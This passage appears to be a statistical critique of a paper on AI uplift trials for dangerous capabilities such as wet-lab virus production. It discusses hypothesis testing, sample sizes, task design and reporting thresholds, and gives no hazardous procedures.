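The paper concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and outcomes are too hard to measure. It argues that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. In early sessions, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly told people to press red buttons that did not exist. A p-value would not have revealed this error, which might point to a useful safeguard, such as having models refuse to give instructions for certain equipment.

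Differences between people are a weaker reason to avoid statistical inference than they seem. Random assignment deals with them, and although they widen the interval, readers need to know how uncertain the result is. The paper also makes an inference when it describes its results as consistent with uplift. For the confirmed products, the method that Hong and colleagues use for differences gives an interval from 32 points worse with AI to 60 points better, so the results are also consistent with AI making performance worse.

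Its rule for choosing a sample size has a similar problem. It proposes an AI arm of about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up on AI after a failure, which means at least 100 people if that probability is 1%. The stated aim is to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but a group of 100 has a 37% chance of showing no cases. A 95% chance of seeing at least one requires about 300 people.

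The paper's advice on design is better. It recommends dividing a task into segments that people can attempt even after failing an earlier one. In the wet-lab trial, nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture, so the trial was less likely to detect an effect on the later task. The paper also recommends tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. The wet-lab trial nearly met this condition but still had little power, because almost nobody completed the sequence with AI either. A pilot therefore needs to test the task both with and without AI.

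A developer with a safety threshold has to decide whether a model crosses it, and a detailed description is not enough to decide that. METR notes that policymakers want a clear yes or no, which messy trials seldom provide, and advises companies to think in advance about which results would trigger safeguards. Developers can specify those results numerically by fixing a margin before the trial. They can still do the descriptive work, which is probably more valuable than the margin in a pilot with ten people.

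McCaslin and colleagues wrote the main STREAM checklist for benchmarks, but several of its items suit small trials equally well. These include stating which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, reporting uncertainty, and giving the conditions under which a developer's conclusions would be wrong. For a small uplift trial, this means publishing the smallest effect the trial had a good chance of detecting and the largest effect consistent with its results.
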